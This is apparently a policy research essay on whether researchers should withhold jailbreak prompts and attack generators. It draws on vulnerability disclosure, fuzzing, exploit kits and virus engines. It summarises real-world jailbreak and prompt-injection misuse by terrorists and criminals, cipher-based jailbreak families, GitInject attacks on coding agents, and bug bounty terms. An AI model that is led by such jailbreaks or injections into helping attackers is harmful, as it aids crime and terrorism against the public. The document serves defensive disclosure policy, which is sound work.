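Several publications reported these findings, but they all depend on the same 27 people. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and they know only the models they used before leaving. The evidence that the training took place seems strong, but it is less clear how often the jailbreaks worked or how much the answers helped.

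The training might have involved handing out finished prompts or teaching people to write their own, and withholding academic prompts would interfere only with the first. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich calls for testing safeguards against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". The average member's skill doesn't matter very much in such a group, as in a criminal service, because only one member needs to be able to produce a working prompt.

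The other claim, that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, is much harder to assess. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make it in passing, without naming the group or the model. Anthropic describes hacking by several Russian-speaking groups, but those accounts are about stolen keys, fake reselling and automated attacks, not jailbreak prompts.

The nearest case is a Russian-speaking criminal who fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed its keys. This was a prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to an AI system that works for someone else, rather than a jailbreak. Some Russian criminals have very likely used jailbreaks, but the claim that they do is too vague to show where they get their prompts.

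### Offenders who need no jailbreak prompt

Some offenders can simply ask the model for what they want. The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested AI models on prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and the models refused only 57% of them, according to ASIS International. This suggests that terrorists can get some of what they want without a jailbreak, though the rate of dangerous help may be lower than 43% because some requests may have been harmless and some answers useless. A former Boko Haram member told Juelich, in an account quoted by ADF Magazine, that they typed or spoke a question and the AI answered it.

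Others make requests that look innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware that prompts Gemini for a short program, then uses that program to fetch and run more malware. Google notes that the request is unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. A better jailbreak prompt wouldn't help, because Gemini doesn't refuse the request.

Open-weight models are another option. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Russian government hackers used one from the Chinese company Alibaba in a 2025 operation against Ukraine. Their malware queried the model for commands to collect documents and system information, then ran whatever commands it returned. An offender can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing, or download a copy that someone else has modified.

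Many offenders still go to a lot of trouble to use commercial models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that criminals struggled to develop their own models and relied on established ones such as Gemini. Xanthorox was advertised as running its own model but didn't. People would also have little reason to trade stolen Claude access if a free model were just as useful. Offenders may want better answers, or may only want to avoid the expense of running a large model themselves. Either way, a prompt that gets past a commercial service's safeguards has some value to them.

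Withholding jailbreak prompts may be most valuable for the strongest models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The other offenders used the less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic credits strong safeguards with greatly reducing what Mythos and Fable will do for a hacker. If that is right, a jailbreak prompt for either model would give offenders help they can't easily get elsewhere.

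### Why nobody may notice an attack generator

No academic attack generators appear in Google's reports from February and May 2026, or in the hacking cases Anthropic published in September. This is only weak evidence that offenders don't use them.

If an offender searches for attack prompts on a private copy of an open-weight model, a commercial provider sees only the finished prompt and can't easily tell whether the offender wrote it, copied it or generated it with a tool. Google's January 2025 study covered only the Gemini web app, but a generator would normally send its attempts through an API.

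Suppose a company has a 5% chance of detecting a case of generator use, recognising it and publishing it. If there were 20 independent cases, the chance that none became public would be

(1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 36%

With a 1% chance per case, it would be 82%. These percentages are invented, but the true chance could easily be that low for a skilled user.

Companies also notice failed jailbreaks more easily than successful ones, because a refusal marks the request as suspicious, while a good jailbreak prompt may get past the detector as well as the model. The copied prompts that Google caught may therefore have been worse than the ones it missed. Google also starts from hacking groups it already tracks, so its reports contain little about teenagers or lone fraudsters, who are the people most likely to copy a prompt and give up if it fails.

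The choice of which cases to publish adds another bias. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". Someone who pastes in a prompt from Reddit and asks for a scam email is neither notable nor novel, so copying could be very common and still hardly appear in these reports.

Some of the hackers in the reports could certainly run an attack generator. In several of Anthropic's cases, hackers had downloaded and used public software that attacks computer systems with AI agents. Russian spies had AI agents rewrite their malware until security products stopped detecting it, much as an attack generator rewrites prompts until one works. A Chinese group that included two undergraduates automated its search for software flaws and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

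The simplest explanation for the lack of generators is that these hackers haven't needed them. A false story takes a minute to write and has worked often enough. If developers learn to see through such stories, people with the skills to use generators will have more reason to do so, and people without those skills will have more use for finished prompts.

AI companies could measure the copying. They already have the prompts from accounts they banned, and could report what share closely matched prompts that were public at the time. That figure would leave out offenders they never caught, but even a rough percentage would be more useful than Google's "handful" for deciding whether to withhold prompts.

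## Vulnerability disclosure in software, and reporting jailbreaks to AI developers

Software security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, because explaining a flaw publicly also explains it to criminals. They usually handle this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately first and publish it later. Withholding jailbreak prompts resembles the private stage, but in software that stage has an end date and exists to give developers time to fix the flaw.

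### From private report to publication

The researcher normally starts by reporting the flaw to the vendor, the company or volunteer group that maintains the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors' software, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988. CERT/CC checks each report and turns away some valid ones because they are minor or it lacks the time. If it accepts a report, it contacts the vendor and begins an embargo, an agreed period during which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. The vendor uses that time to write and release a fix, and CERT/CC then publishes a description of the flaw.

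Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Before publishing, it also tells outside experts and other vendors who could help, often including vendors whose products don't have the flaw. It publishes unfixed flaws because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish tend to release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

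The nearest software equivalent of a jailbreak prompt is a proof of concept, which is code or input that shows a flaw can be exploited. Researchers usually send it to the vendor with the first report so that the vendor can reproduce the flaw. Practices differ on whether to publish it. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule in 2000, it said it would still not publish exploit code, according to Government Technology. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, withholds its proofs of concept only until the deadline. In 2025 the team began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but Willis (2025) promised that the team would not release technical details or proof-of-concept code before the deadline.

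Researchers who never release their jailbreak prompts are closer to CERT/CC's position in 2000 than to Project Zero's, although CERT/CC did not also publish software that wrote the exploits.

Embargoes are getting shorter. Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, waited another 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that from 13 November 2026 the team would publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, with few exceptions. The limit drops to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) similarly cuts the company's 90-day window for flaws it reports in other people's software to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027.

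Both organisations made the change largely because AI has increased the chance that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant daily risk, that this chance used to be 10% over 90 days and about 3.5% over 30 days. If AI raises the 90-day chance to 50%, even a 30-day embargo carries a risk of about 21%.

A group that publishes an attack generator intends other people to run it, which makes them likely to rediscover the prompts the group withheld. Silvanovich and Anthropic are shortening embargoes for flaws that attackers might find with their own tools, whereas here attackers can use the tool the researchers published.

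### Public fuzzers with private crash inputs

The closest software parallel to an attack generator is the fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. The most popular fuzzers are public, and attackers can use them as easily as defenders can. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them on open-source projects and privately reports the bugs it finds to each project, normally with the input that caused the crash.

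Under OSS-Fuzz's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, a report becomes public after 90 days or when the project releases a fix, whichever comes first. A project that has scheduled a fix can get up to 14 more days. OSS-Fuzz, like the Munich group with IHO, uses a public tool and keeps the findings private, but it sets a deadline for releasing them.

An attacker can run the same fuzzer on the same code, so the secrecy mainly protects Google's head start, which was large. According to Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. They also found that the time needed to find a known bug again falls in proportion to the number of machines. A bug that took all 25,000 machines an hour would therefore take a single machine nearly three years. (This is an extreme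 case, because Google divides its machines among many projects, and fuzzers find some bugs within minutes.)

The Munich group had no comparable head start on most of its targets, because someone with a suitable checkpoint could find equivalent prompts within minutes. A withheld prompt is more like a hard-to-find bug when the target is one of the best-protected commercial models.

New bugs are much more expensive to find than known ones. Böhme and Falk used more than four years' worth of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs, and found that each additional bug in a fixed period multiplies the number of machines needed. If each new bug requires twice as many machines,

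machines needed for n more bugs = 2^n × current machines

If each additional bug requires twice as many machines, five more bugs require 32 times as many, and ten more require 1,024 times as many. The researchers simulated the extra machines by shortening the recorded times of ordinary runs, rather than running experiments at that scale. They ignored the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the real number needed would be higher.

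One of their hypothetical cases shows how this helps defenders. Google runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five more bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month will find at most five bugs.

The attacker's effort rises this steeply only because Google fixed the bugs. If Google had kept the crash inputs secret but left the bugs unfixed, the attacker would only have needed to find the same five bugs again, which takes little effort. Similarly, when researchers withhold jailbreak prompts but nobody fixes the model, attackers have the much easier task of rediscovering what the researchers found.

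The rule also applies only to attackers using the same tool, so a developer can fix everything one generator finds and still be vulnerable to a newer one. Silvanovich says that Project Zero, using AI, now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Attack generators improve too, and IHO often got past a defence that had stopped most attacks from an older public generator.

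### Where the parallel breaks down

A software bug is usually a specific mistake, and correcting it disables every input that depended on it. Jailbreak prompts are harder to separate into distinct flaws. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a single type of jailbreak with about 4 × 10^26 variants, too many to block one at a time, so the developer has to recognise the whole family. In experiments with retrained filters, one example was enough to block most new attacks from the same family, so the number of families probably matters more than the number of prompts.

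Not everyone agrees that developers should get the prompts at all. Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers about the general failure and which safety property it affects, but withholding the benchmark's prompts, because a developer who had them could train a model to pass those particular tests. That makes sense for a benchmark that will reuse its prompts. A research group that has finished with its prompts has less reason to withhold them from the developer, who needs examples to build and test a filter.

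Hosted models are in some ways easier to repair than ordinary software, because customers don't have to install an update. Attackers study software updates to find the flaws being fixed, and Silvanovich now assumes that they can do so almost immediately. A new filter on a hosted model gives them much less to study, although they can still probe it. An embargo on a jailbreak prompt should therefore work well if the developer receives the prompt and acts on it.

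Open-weight models are a much worse fit for vulnerability disclosure, because someone who downloads one to misuse it wants the flaw to stay and will keep the old copy. Software has a milder version of this problem, which Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A company that makes a component, such as a chip driver, may have a fix ready long before the companies that build products with it pass the fix on. But those companies and their customers want the fix, because the flaw exposes them to attack.

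A jailbreak can also need fixes from several developers if the prompt works on each of their models. Project Zero faced this problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected processors from several manufacturers, and extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days. Such extensions were rare, with only 10 in 2,103 cases (Project Zero, 2019). Jailbreaks may require companies to coordinate fairly often, since many of the attacks replayed in *ContextualJailbreak* worked on models from more than one company.

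Researchers who withhold jailbreak prompts tend not to set a deadline for publishing them, and none of the four generator papers compared earlier sets one. In software, a deadline puts pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw. Project Zero compared reports on the same product over seven years and found that the vendor had become 40% faster to respond. It credits its consistent enforcement of deadlines, though other things may have changed at that vendor in that time. An AI developer has no such reason to hurry if the prompt will never be published.

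A 90-day disclosure deadline like Project Zero's would be hard to defend for open-weight models, because publishing after 90 days would give copiers a working prompt when no fix was coming. A deadline is easier to defend for hosted models, provided the developer has a way to receive the report and someone to read it.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the ways outside researchers could report jailbreaks and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete one. Both companies run bug bounty programmes that pay people who report flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

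| Company | Route | Conditions or result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts and findings |
| Anthropic | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | As above, and the agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme for Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without payment or a non-disclosure agreement |
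| Google | Feedback button or legal form inside the product | No acknowledgement from the button, and no promise of action from the form |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | No route described |

Under the two bounties, the researcher needs the company's consent to tell anyone else, and this restriction has no end date. An academic group that plans to publish an attack generator could hardly agree to this. The terms also seem unclear about whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model fails against the same prompt. CERT/CC, by contrast, shares a flaw with every vendor that might help.

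Researchers who test for harmful answers outside the bounties break most developers' usage rules. The legal protection that companies promise to security researchers may not cover this testing where a programme excludes jailbreaks.

Google says it does not use disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That may well be true of making a model robust in general, and it is a fair objection to a 30-day or even a 90-day deadline. It is a weaker objection to accepting detailed reports, because a developer has to learn about a flaw before it can start even a long repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button and found that it let them mark a particular answer as unsafe but not describe a jailbreak method.

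Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to ordinary software practice. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. A better reason for treating cyber and weapons-related jailbreaks differently may be that instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. But that justifies keeping only the answers secret, and Anthropic's agreement for weapons-related reports also covers the jailbreak itself, even after it has been fixed.

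They also suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence later. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains why any particular developer stayed silent. Their article quotes Google's position and the terms of the two bounties but includes no company's reply to the criticism, so it mostly presents one side.

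### Attempts to build a better system

One practical obstacle is that companies grade reports by their own, often unpublished, rules, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another considers it minor. Anthropic has started to address this for cyberattacks with a public Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale makes it easier to decide which reports need urgent work, but it doesn't require companies to do that work.

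In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early project that depends on AI companies choosing to take part. CERT/CC can also decline reports, as it does with software, and would have many to decline if it received large numbers of automatically generated jailbreaks.

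Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, stopped using CERT/CC's reporting platform in September and moved to its own. Researchers who want both CISA and CERT/CC to see a jailbreak may now have to check that their report reaches each of them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearing house to handle jailbreaks for the whole industry. It would verify who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would get a limited embargo to fix their models. Afterwards the clearing house would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies supply, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

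This would deal with transfer between models much better than the current bounties do. It would also spare research groups from finding a contact at every company when a generator works on a dozen models. The weak point is enforcement. A software vendor can ignore CERT/CC, but it knows CERT/CC will normally publish the details after 45 days. AI companies would have to fund and cooperate with a body whose statistics might embarrass them.

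Even these reformers don't ask for the prompts to become public. Under the interim non-disclosure agreements they propose, researchers could describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or a reasonable period, but would have to keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential indefinitely, except from governments and other affected developers. This would put some public pressure on the company without giving others a prompt to copy. The same approach would suit researchers who publish a generator but withhold its prompts. They could commit to a date for reporting which developers had fixed their models, and keep the prompts private after that.

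### Two papers that told the companies first

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested 11 prompt injection attacks on AI agents that automatically review and maintain software projects. Agents from all four AI providers were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The team sent full details and suggested fixes to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, waited for an agreed period, whose length they don't state, and then published the testing software and the attack inputs. They did not separately report two of the attacks because others had already described that type publicly.

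This is close to Project Zero's approach, because the end of the period triggered publication, whether or not the providers had fixed everything. In the results, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models resisted one important type of attack, while the newest Google model was still vulnerable to it. Isbarov and colleagues note that any of these results may have changed since they notified the providers.

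Publication also allowed defenders to act. Thousands of software projects run these agents with their own settings, and their maintainers can reduce the risk by changing those settings without waiting for the AI company. In one comparison, a one-line change stopped three of nine attacks without impairing the agent's ordinary work. A stricter combination of settings stopped all nine, but the agent then completed only three of five ordinary tasks.

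Withholding the exact wording would have protected very little. The team had an AI model rewrite two of the successful attacks in ten ways each, and all 20 versions worked. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that anyone who understood the published description could have written a working version.

GitInject's disclosure process doesn't transfer easily to jailbreaks. Its attacks can steal passwords and access keys, which companies' security programmes already cover, so they were probably easier to report than jailbreaks are. Also, most people can't change a commercial chatbot's safeguards, so the defenders who gain from a published jailbreak prompt are mainly the chatbot's developer, who could have received the prompt privately, and researchers who build defences.

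The cipher study shows how uneven the routes for reporting jailbreaks are. Rivasseau found an attack that fully worked on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3, and on GPT-5.5 when combined with a known jailbreak. Rivasseau emailed Anthropic in April and again in May, received no useful answer, and then wrote to individual researchers there, one of whom agreed to pass on a detailed report. Google never answered two reports submitted through Gemini. OpenAI responded within days to a report on its content form and passed the findings to the responsible teams. The paper doesn't record OpenAI asking anyone to join a bounty.

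These reports support much of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, especially at Google. But OpenAI's response suggests that a researcher can sometimes reach the right people without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer cyber programme would not have helped Rivasseau, because it covers only Fable 5. One researcher's experience is weak evidence of how any of these companies usually behaves.

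Rivasseau says the findings will stay unreleased "for now" to give the companies time to work on the problem. The reason for withholding them was therefore the difficulty of the repair, not the silence from two of the companies. The paper's disclosure section gives no end date. But the paper, which explains the method and its results, has been public since September 2026, about four months after the last reports. The statement that the findings are unreleased may have been left over from a confidential conference submission. The companies had some time to prepare, though Google may never have noticed the reports.

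## What followed the public release of exploit tools and exploit kits

People have published software attack tools since at least the early 1990s, often despite loud warnings. What happened after those releases gives some idea of what to expect from public attack generators.

### From a vulnerability report to a rented exploit kit

An attacker has to learn that a software flaw exists, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), make it work on a particular victim's computer, attach whatever program they want to run there, and get it all to the victim. A vulnerability report covers the first step. A proof of concept also provides much of the exploit, though many only crash the flawed software or do something harmless to show that the flaw is real.

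Metasploit, the best-known testing framework, contains a large collection of ready-made exploits. HD Moore released it in 2003, and security testers use it to check their clients' defences. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses what to run after the break-in, but still needs to know which exploit suits the target and what to do once inside.

Criminal exploit kits such as Blackhole and Angler, both from the early 2010s, automated most of the remaining work. Customers rented access to a kit, which ran on a web server, and its owner kept the exploits up to date. When someone opened a page that led to the kit, it checked their browser for outdated software, chose a matching exploit and installed the customer's malware.

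| Release | Work it saves the attacker | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | Finding the flaw | Writing, adapting and delivering an exploit |
| Proof of concept | Finding the flaw and much of the writing | Making the exploit reliable and delivering it |
| Testing framework | Writing the exploit and most of the adapting | Choosing targets and running the attack |
| Exploit kit | Nearly all the technical work | Paying the rent, supplying malware and attracting visitors |
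| Attack generator | Finding a weakness and writing the prompt | Installing the tool, running it and judging the answers |

An attack generator most resembles a testing framework such as Metasploit. Both work against many targets and are useful to professional testers and to criminals with some technical skill. The main difference is that Metasploit comes with finished exploits, mostly for flaws that already have a patch, while a generator such as IHO writes new prompts for whatever model the user chooses. A single jailbreak prompt is more like a proof of concept. The closest equivalent to the Blackhole exploit kit is a criminal service such as Xanthorox, which sold access to jailbroken commercial models.

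Exploit kits were also easier to shut down than public tools, because customers only rented them and lost access when the owners stopped. Blackhole faded soon after Russian police arrested its author in 2013, and Angler disappeared in 2016, around the time of another set of arrests in Russia. An arrest wouldn't remove a public generator from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

### SATAN, 1995

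SATAN was a free program that scanned computers on a network for known security problems and explained how to fix them. Before Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it in April 1995, the *Oakland Tribune* compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses" and the *San Jose Mercury* compared it to distributing rocket launchers, according to *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection on Farmer's website. In Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*, Farmer recalled that his employer, Silicon Graphics, wanted to turn SATAN into a product, restrict it to the company's customers or stop its release. He refused and lost his job.

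CERT/CC (1995) warned more calmly that the flaws SATAN looked for were not new, but that a widely available, easy tool for finding them increased the threat to anyone who hadn't fixed them. Others could also extend SATAN to look for more flaws or to break in. The Independent similarly reported at the time that all the flaws were already public, but that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to find the information.

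SATAN reported problems without exploiting them. In the release note, Venema (1995), *satan*, its developers wrote that they had more intrusive tools but did not intend to release them, and that intruders already had such tools.

The predicted wave of attacks doesn't show up in the records. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* list 2,341 reported incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, an increase of 3%. Howard (1998) counted the incidents again from CERT/CC's files for *Security Incidents on the Internet* and found a slight fall between those two years, after increases of at least 41% in every earlier year. Only 2.6% of the incident records from 1989 to 1995 mentioned any scanner. These counts are crude, because one incident could involve hundreds of sites and many victims never noticed or reported a break-in. But a disaster on the scale newspapers predicted would probably still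 have shown up in them.

One reason may be that SATAN was awkward for criminals to use. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995) pointed out in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that it needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, as well as a web browser and another package that many intruders couldn't set up. (Klaus had written a competing scanner and advertised it in the same message.) SATAN's scans were also easy to notice in the target's logs.

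The results for defenders were also disappointing, with many holes still open after twenty months of free access to a scanner that explained the fixes. Farmer's survey of 1,734 computers running websites for banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations, published in *Conclusions and Recommendations* in December 1996, found that about 65% had security problems and 31% were open to anyone who could type a few commands or run a public program. In a random comparison group of 469, the figures were 33% and 17%. Farmer calls these figures upper limits, and there is no earlier survey to compare them with.

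Automated attacks did become routine later. Reported incidents rose from 2,134 in 1997 to 9,859 in 1999, and CERT/CC stopped publishing the count in 2004 because automated tools had made attacks too common for the count to be very informative. By then attackers had many tools that were much better than SATAN for breaking in. SATAN was a clumsy scanner that found known flaws, so its history is less reassuring about a generator that produces working attacks on flaws nobody has fixed.

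### Virus engines and what gave them away

The mutation engines of the early 1990s are a closer match, because they kept producing new variations of an attack. Antivirus programs looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus. Virus writers responded by encrypting the virus with a different key in each infected file. The short routine that decrypted the virus could not itself be encrypted, so antivirus programs looked for that instead. Mutation engines made this harder by writing a new decryption routine for every infection. According to *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), some engines could write billions of billions of billions of these routines.

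In early 1992, a Bulgarian virus writer called Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine on several computer bulletin boards. The release included instructions and a telephone number for technical support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*. Any virus writer could then attach the engine to an ordinary virus.

Researchers expected a flood of viruses made with the engine but got only a dozen or two, according to *1992 Michelangelo*, a history by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software. A scanner that could detect one of these viruses could detect nearly all of them, so virus writers had little reason to use the engine. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reports that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, found the viruses by looking for traits of the engine rather than of any particular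 virus.

The better antivirus companies first shipped detectors that caught between 90% and 99% of cases, and later shipped ones that caught them all. As other engines appeared, each needed its own detector. Nachenberg writes that these could take days or months to produce and might raise false alarms. The more general solution was to run a suspicious file in a simulated computer. If the file contained an encrypted virus, the virus decrypted itself, and the scanner could then search for the fixed code underneath. That cut the time for handling a new virus of this kind to minutes or hours.

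The other kind of public tool was the virus construction kit, which let people with no programming skill put together a virus from a menu. Two appeared in mid-1992, and within a year people had used them to make dozens of viruses. The Mutation Engine was technically far more impressive but led to fewer viruses, which suggests that ease of use mattered more than sophistication.

The Mutation Engine supports one argument for publishing an attack generator. Defenders who have the generator can produce as many examples as they like and look for features the prompts share, which a small set of published prompts might not reveal. The experiments with retrained filters worked similarly, using imitations of one prompt to block others from the same family.

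But jailbreak prompts have no fixed core like the virus hidden in the engine's output. The harmful answer is what stays the same across jailbreak prompts for one request. A filter that checks the model's answers doesn't have to recognise the prompt, so it works roughly like the simulated computer. An attacker can try to get around the filter by asking for the answer in disguise, or use an open-weight model that has no filter. An attack generator can also train against a filter, as IHO did, whereas the Mutation Engine changed only when someone released a new version.

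### Attacks before and after exploit code is public

The earliest good data on ready-made exploits come from Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*. They took the three flaws with the most incidents in CERT/CC's records from 1996 to 1999 and read the reports to confirm that each incident involved a successful break-in. Large numbers of attacks began when someone released a script that let unskilled people exploit the flaw, by which time patches were already available. The researchers had expected attacks to build up slowly after a flaw became known.

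They found that the total number of incidents followed a simple formula,

C = I + S × √M

where C is the total so far, M is the number of months since the attacks began, and I and S are constants fitted to each flaw. The square root means that attacks come quickly at first and then tail off. If I is close to zero, half of the first year's incidents happen in the first three months. Data on two further flaws also seemed to fit.

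This is evidence that copiers matter, because people who couldn't have written the exploit presumably carried out many of those attacks. But Browne and colleagues chose the flaws with the most incidents, so their sample leaves out any flaw whose released script few people used.

Later studies cover far more flaws. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, volume 1, analysed 94,597 published flaws for the security company Kenna Security. Exploitation was seven times as likely when exploit code existed, and detected attacks rose fivefold once the code came out. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, volume 7, covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with data from nearly 500 organisations. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and both were true of 1.3%. Attackers had therefore exploited 20% of the flaws with code and 2.6%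 of the rest. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations.

These comparisons don't show that the code caused the attacks. A serious flaw in popular software attracts both researchers who write exploits and criminals who want to break in. Suppose that 10% of flaws are serious, and that public exploit code has no effect on whether attackers exploit a flaw. Half of the serious flaws and 2% of the minor ones get public code. Attackers exploit 30% of the serious flaws and 1% of the minor ones. This hypothetical example gives almost the same figures as the real data.

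| | Kenna Security's data | Invented world where code has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with public code | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Flaws with both | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Exploited, among flaws with code | 20% | 22% |
| Exploited, among flaws without code | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Kenna Security tested whether severity fully explained the gap in attack activity by looking only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, which are among the most dangerous. If it did, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened to nearly 30 times. The test doesn't rule out differences in how widely people use the affected software.

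The company's main finding was that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, relative to the patch, when someone published exploit code before the patch was out. An earlier volume had put the shift at 47 days, but its analysts admitted that public code might only have helped security companies detect attacks sooner, as TMCnet (2020) reported.

Volume 7 tested that explanation. If attacks had been going on unnoticed, detections should have jumped on the day security products became able to recognise them, but less than 0.2% of all detected attack activity fell on that day. When exploit code came before the patch, security products became able to recognise attacks later, and organisations took longer to fix flaws, averaging 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first.

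Kenna Security tested only two other explanations for the 98-day shift, so its claim to have ruled out all of them goes too far. A third is that some vendors are slow to release patches. Suppose that attacks on two flaws both start 100 days after discovery, and that someone publishes code for each on day 60. If one vendor releases a patch on day 30 and the other on day 128, attacks start 70 days after the first patch and 28 days before the second. That is a difference of 98 days, even though the code had no effect. Researchers also sometimes publish code because criminals are already using the flaw.

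Comparisons from before and after a release are stronger evidence because they follow the same flaws, which don't become more severe when an exploit script is published. A flaw may get more publicity after the release, and better detection could account for part of the fivefold rise, but data from the 1990s show the same pattern, so ready-made exploits probably do increase attacks. The size of the effect is uncertain, though "15 times" is almost certainly too high.

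Security companies can use public exploit code as a warning sign without knowing whether it causes attacks or only tends to appear alongside them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, compared this kind of model with simple rules, such as fixing every flaw that has an exploit in Metasploit. Whether the code causes attacks doesn't affect which flaws to fix first, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to publish the code.

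### Which attackers use public tools

Studies of exploit code are closer to the question of publishing prompts, since attackers can copy both. The generator itself is better compared with general attack tools. Critics of publishing such tools argue that free tools spare attackers from developing their own, while supporters say they help defenders train and test their systems. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, tried to bring some data to this debate.

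Litvak and colleagues at the security company Intezer fingerprinted the code of public attack tools and searched for matches in a database of millions of malware samples, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. Gridinsoft's *Hackers are increasingly using open source tools for attacks* reports that the study included 129 open-source tools, and that their users ranged from well-known government hacking groups to small-time fraudsters. The most popular types of tool were libraries for hiding code inside another running program and programs for controlling a computer remotely.

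Testing frameworks are popular with criminals too. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports on a study by the security company Recorded Future, which found more than 10,000 servers that criminals used to control malware in 2020. The criminals most often used Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool.

Criminals use public tools even when the tools require some skill. Government hackers could write their own tools but still use public ones, presumably because these save time and make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. But knowing who uses a tool isn't enough to tell how many attacks would have failed without it, because some groups would have written or bought a replacement.

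Metasploit was 17 years old by the time of the Recorded Future study, and attack generators are much newer. They don't appear in AI companies' misuse reports, but that may mean only that criminals haven't adopted them yet.

Defenders also have less to gain from a public attack generator than from a public exploit tool. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (2020) argues that, before a real attack happens, defenders can fix any flaw that attackers' tools can find. Thousands of companies can run Metasploit on their own networks and install the missing patches. A company that uses a commercial chatbot can run an attack generator on it, but usually has to wait for the developer to improve the safeguards.

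### Export controls on the generator instead of its output

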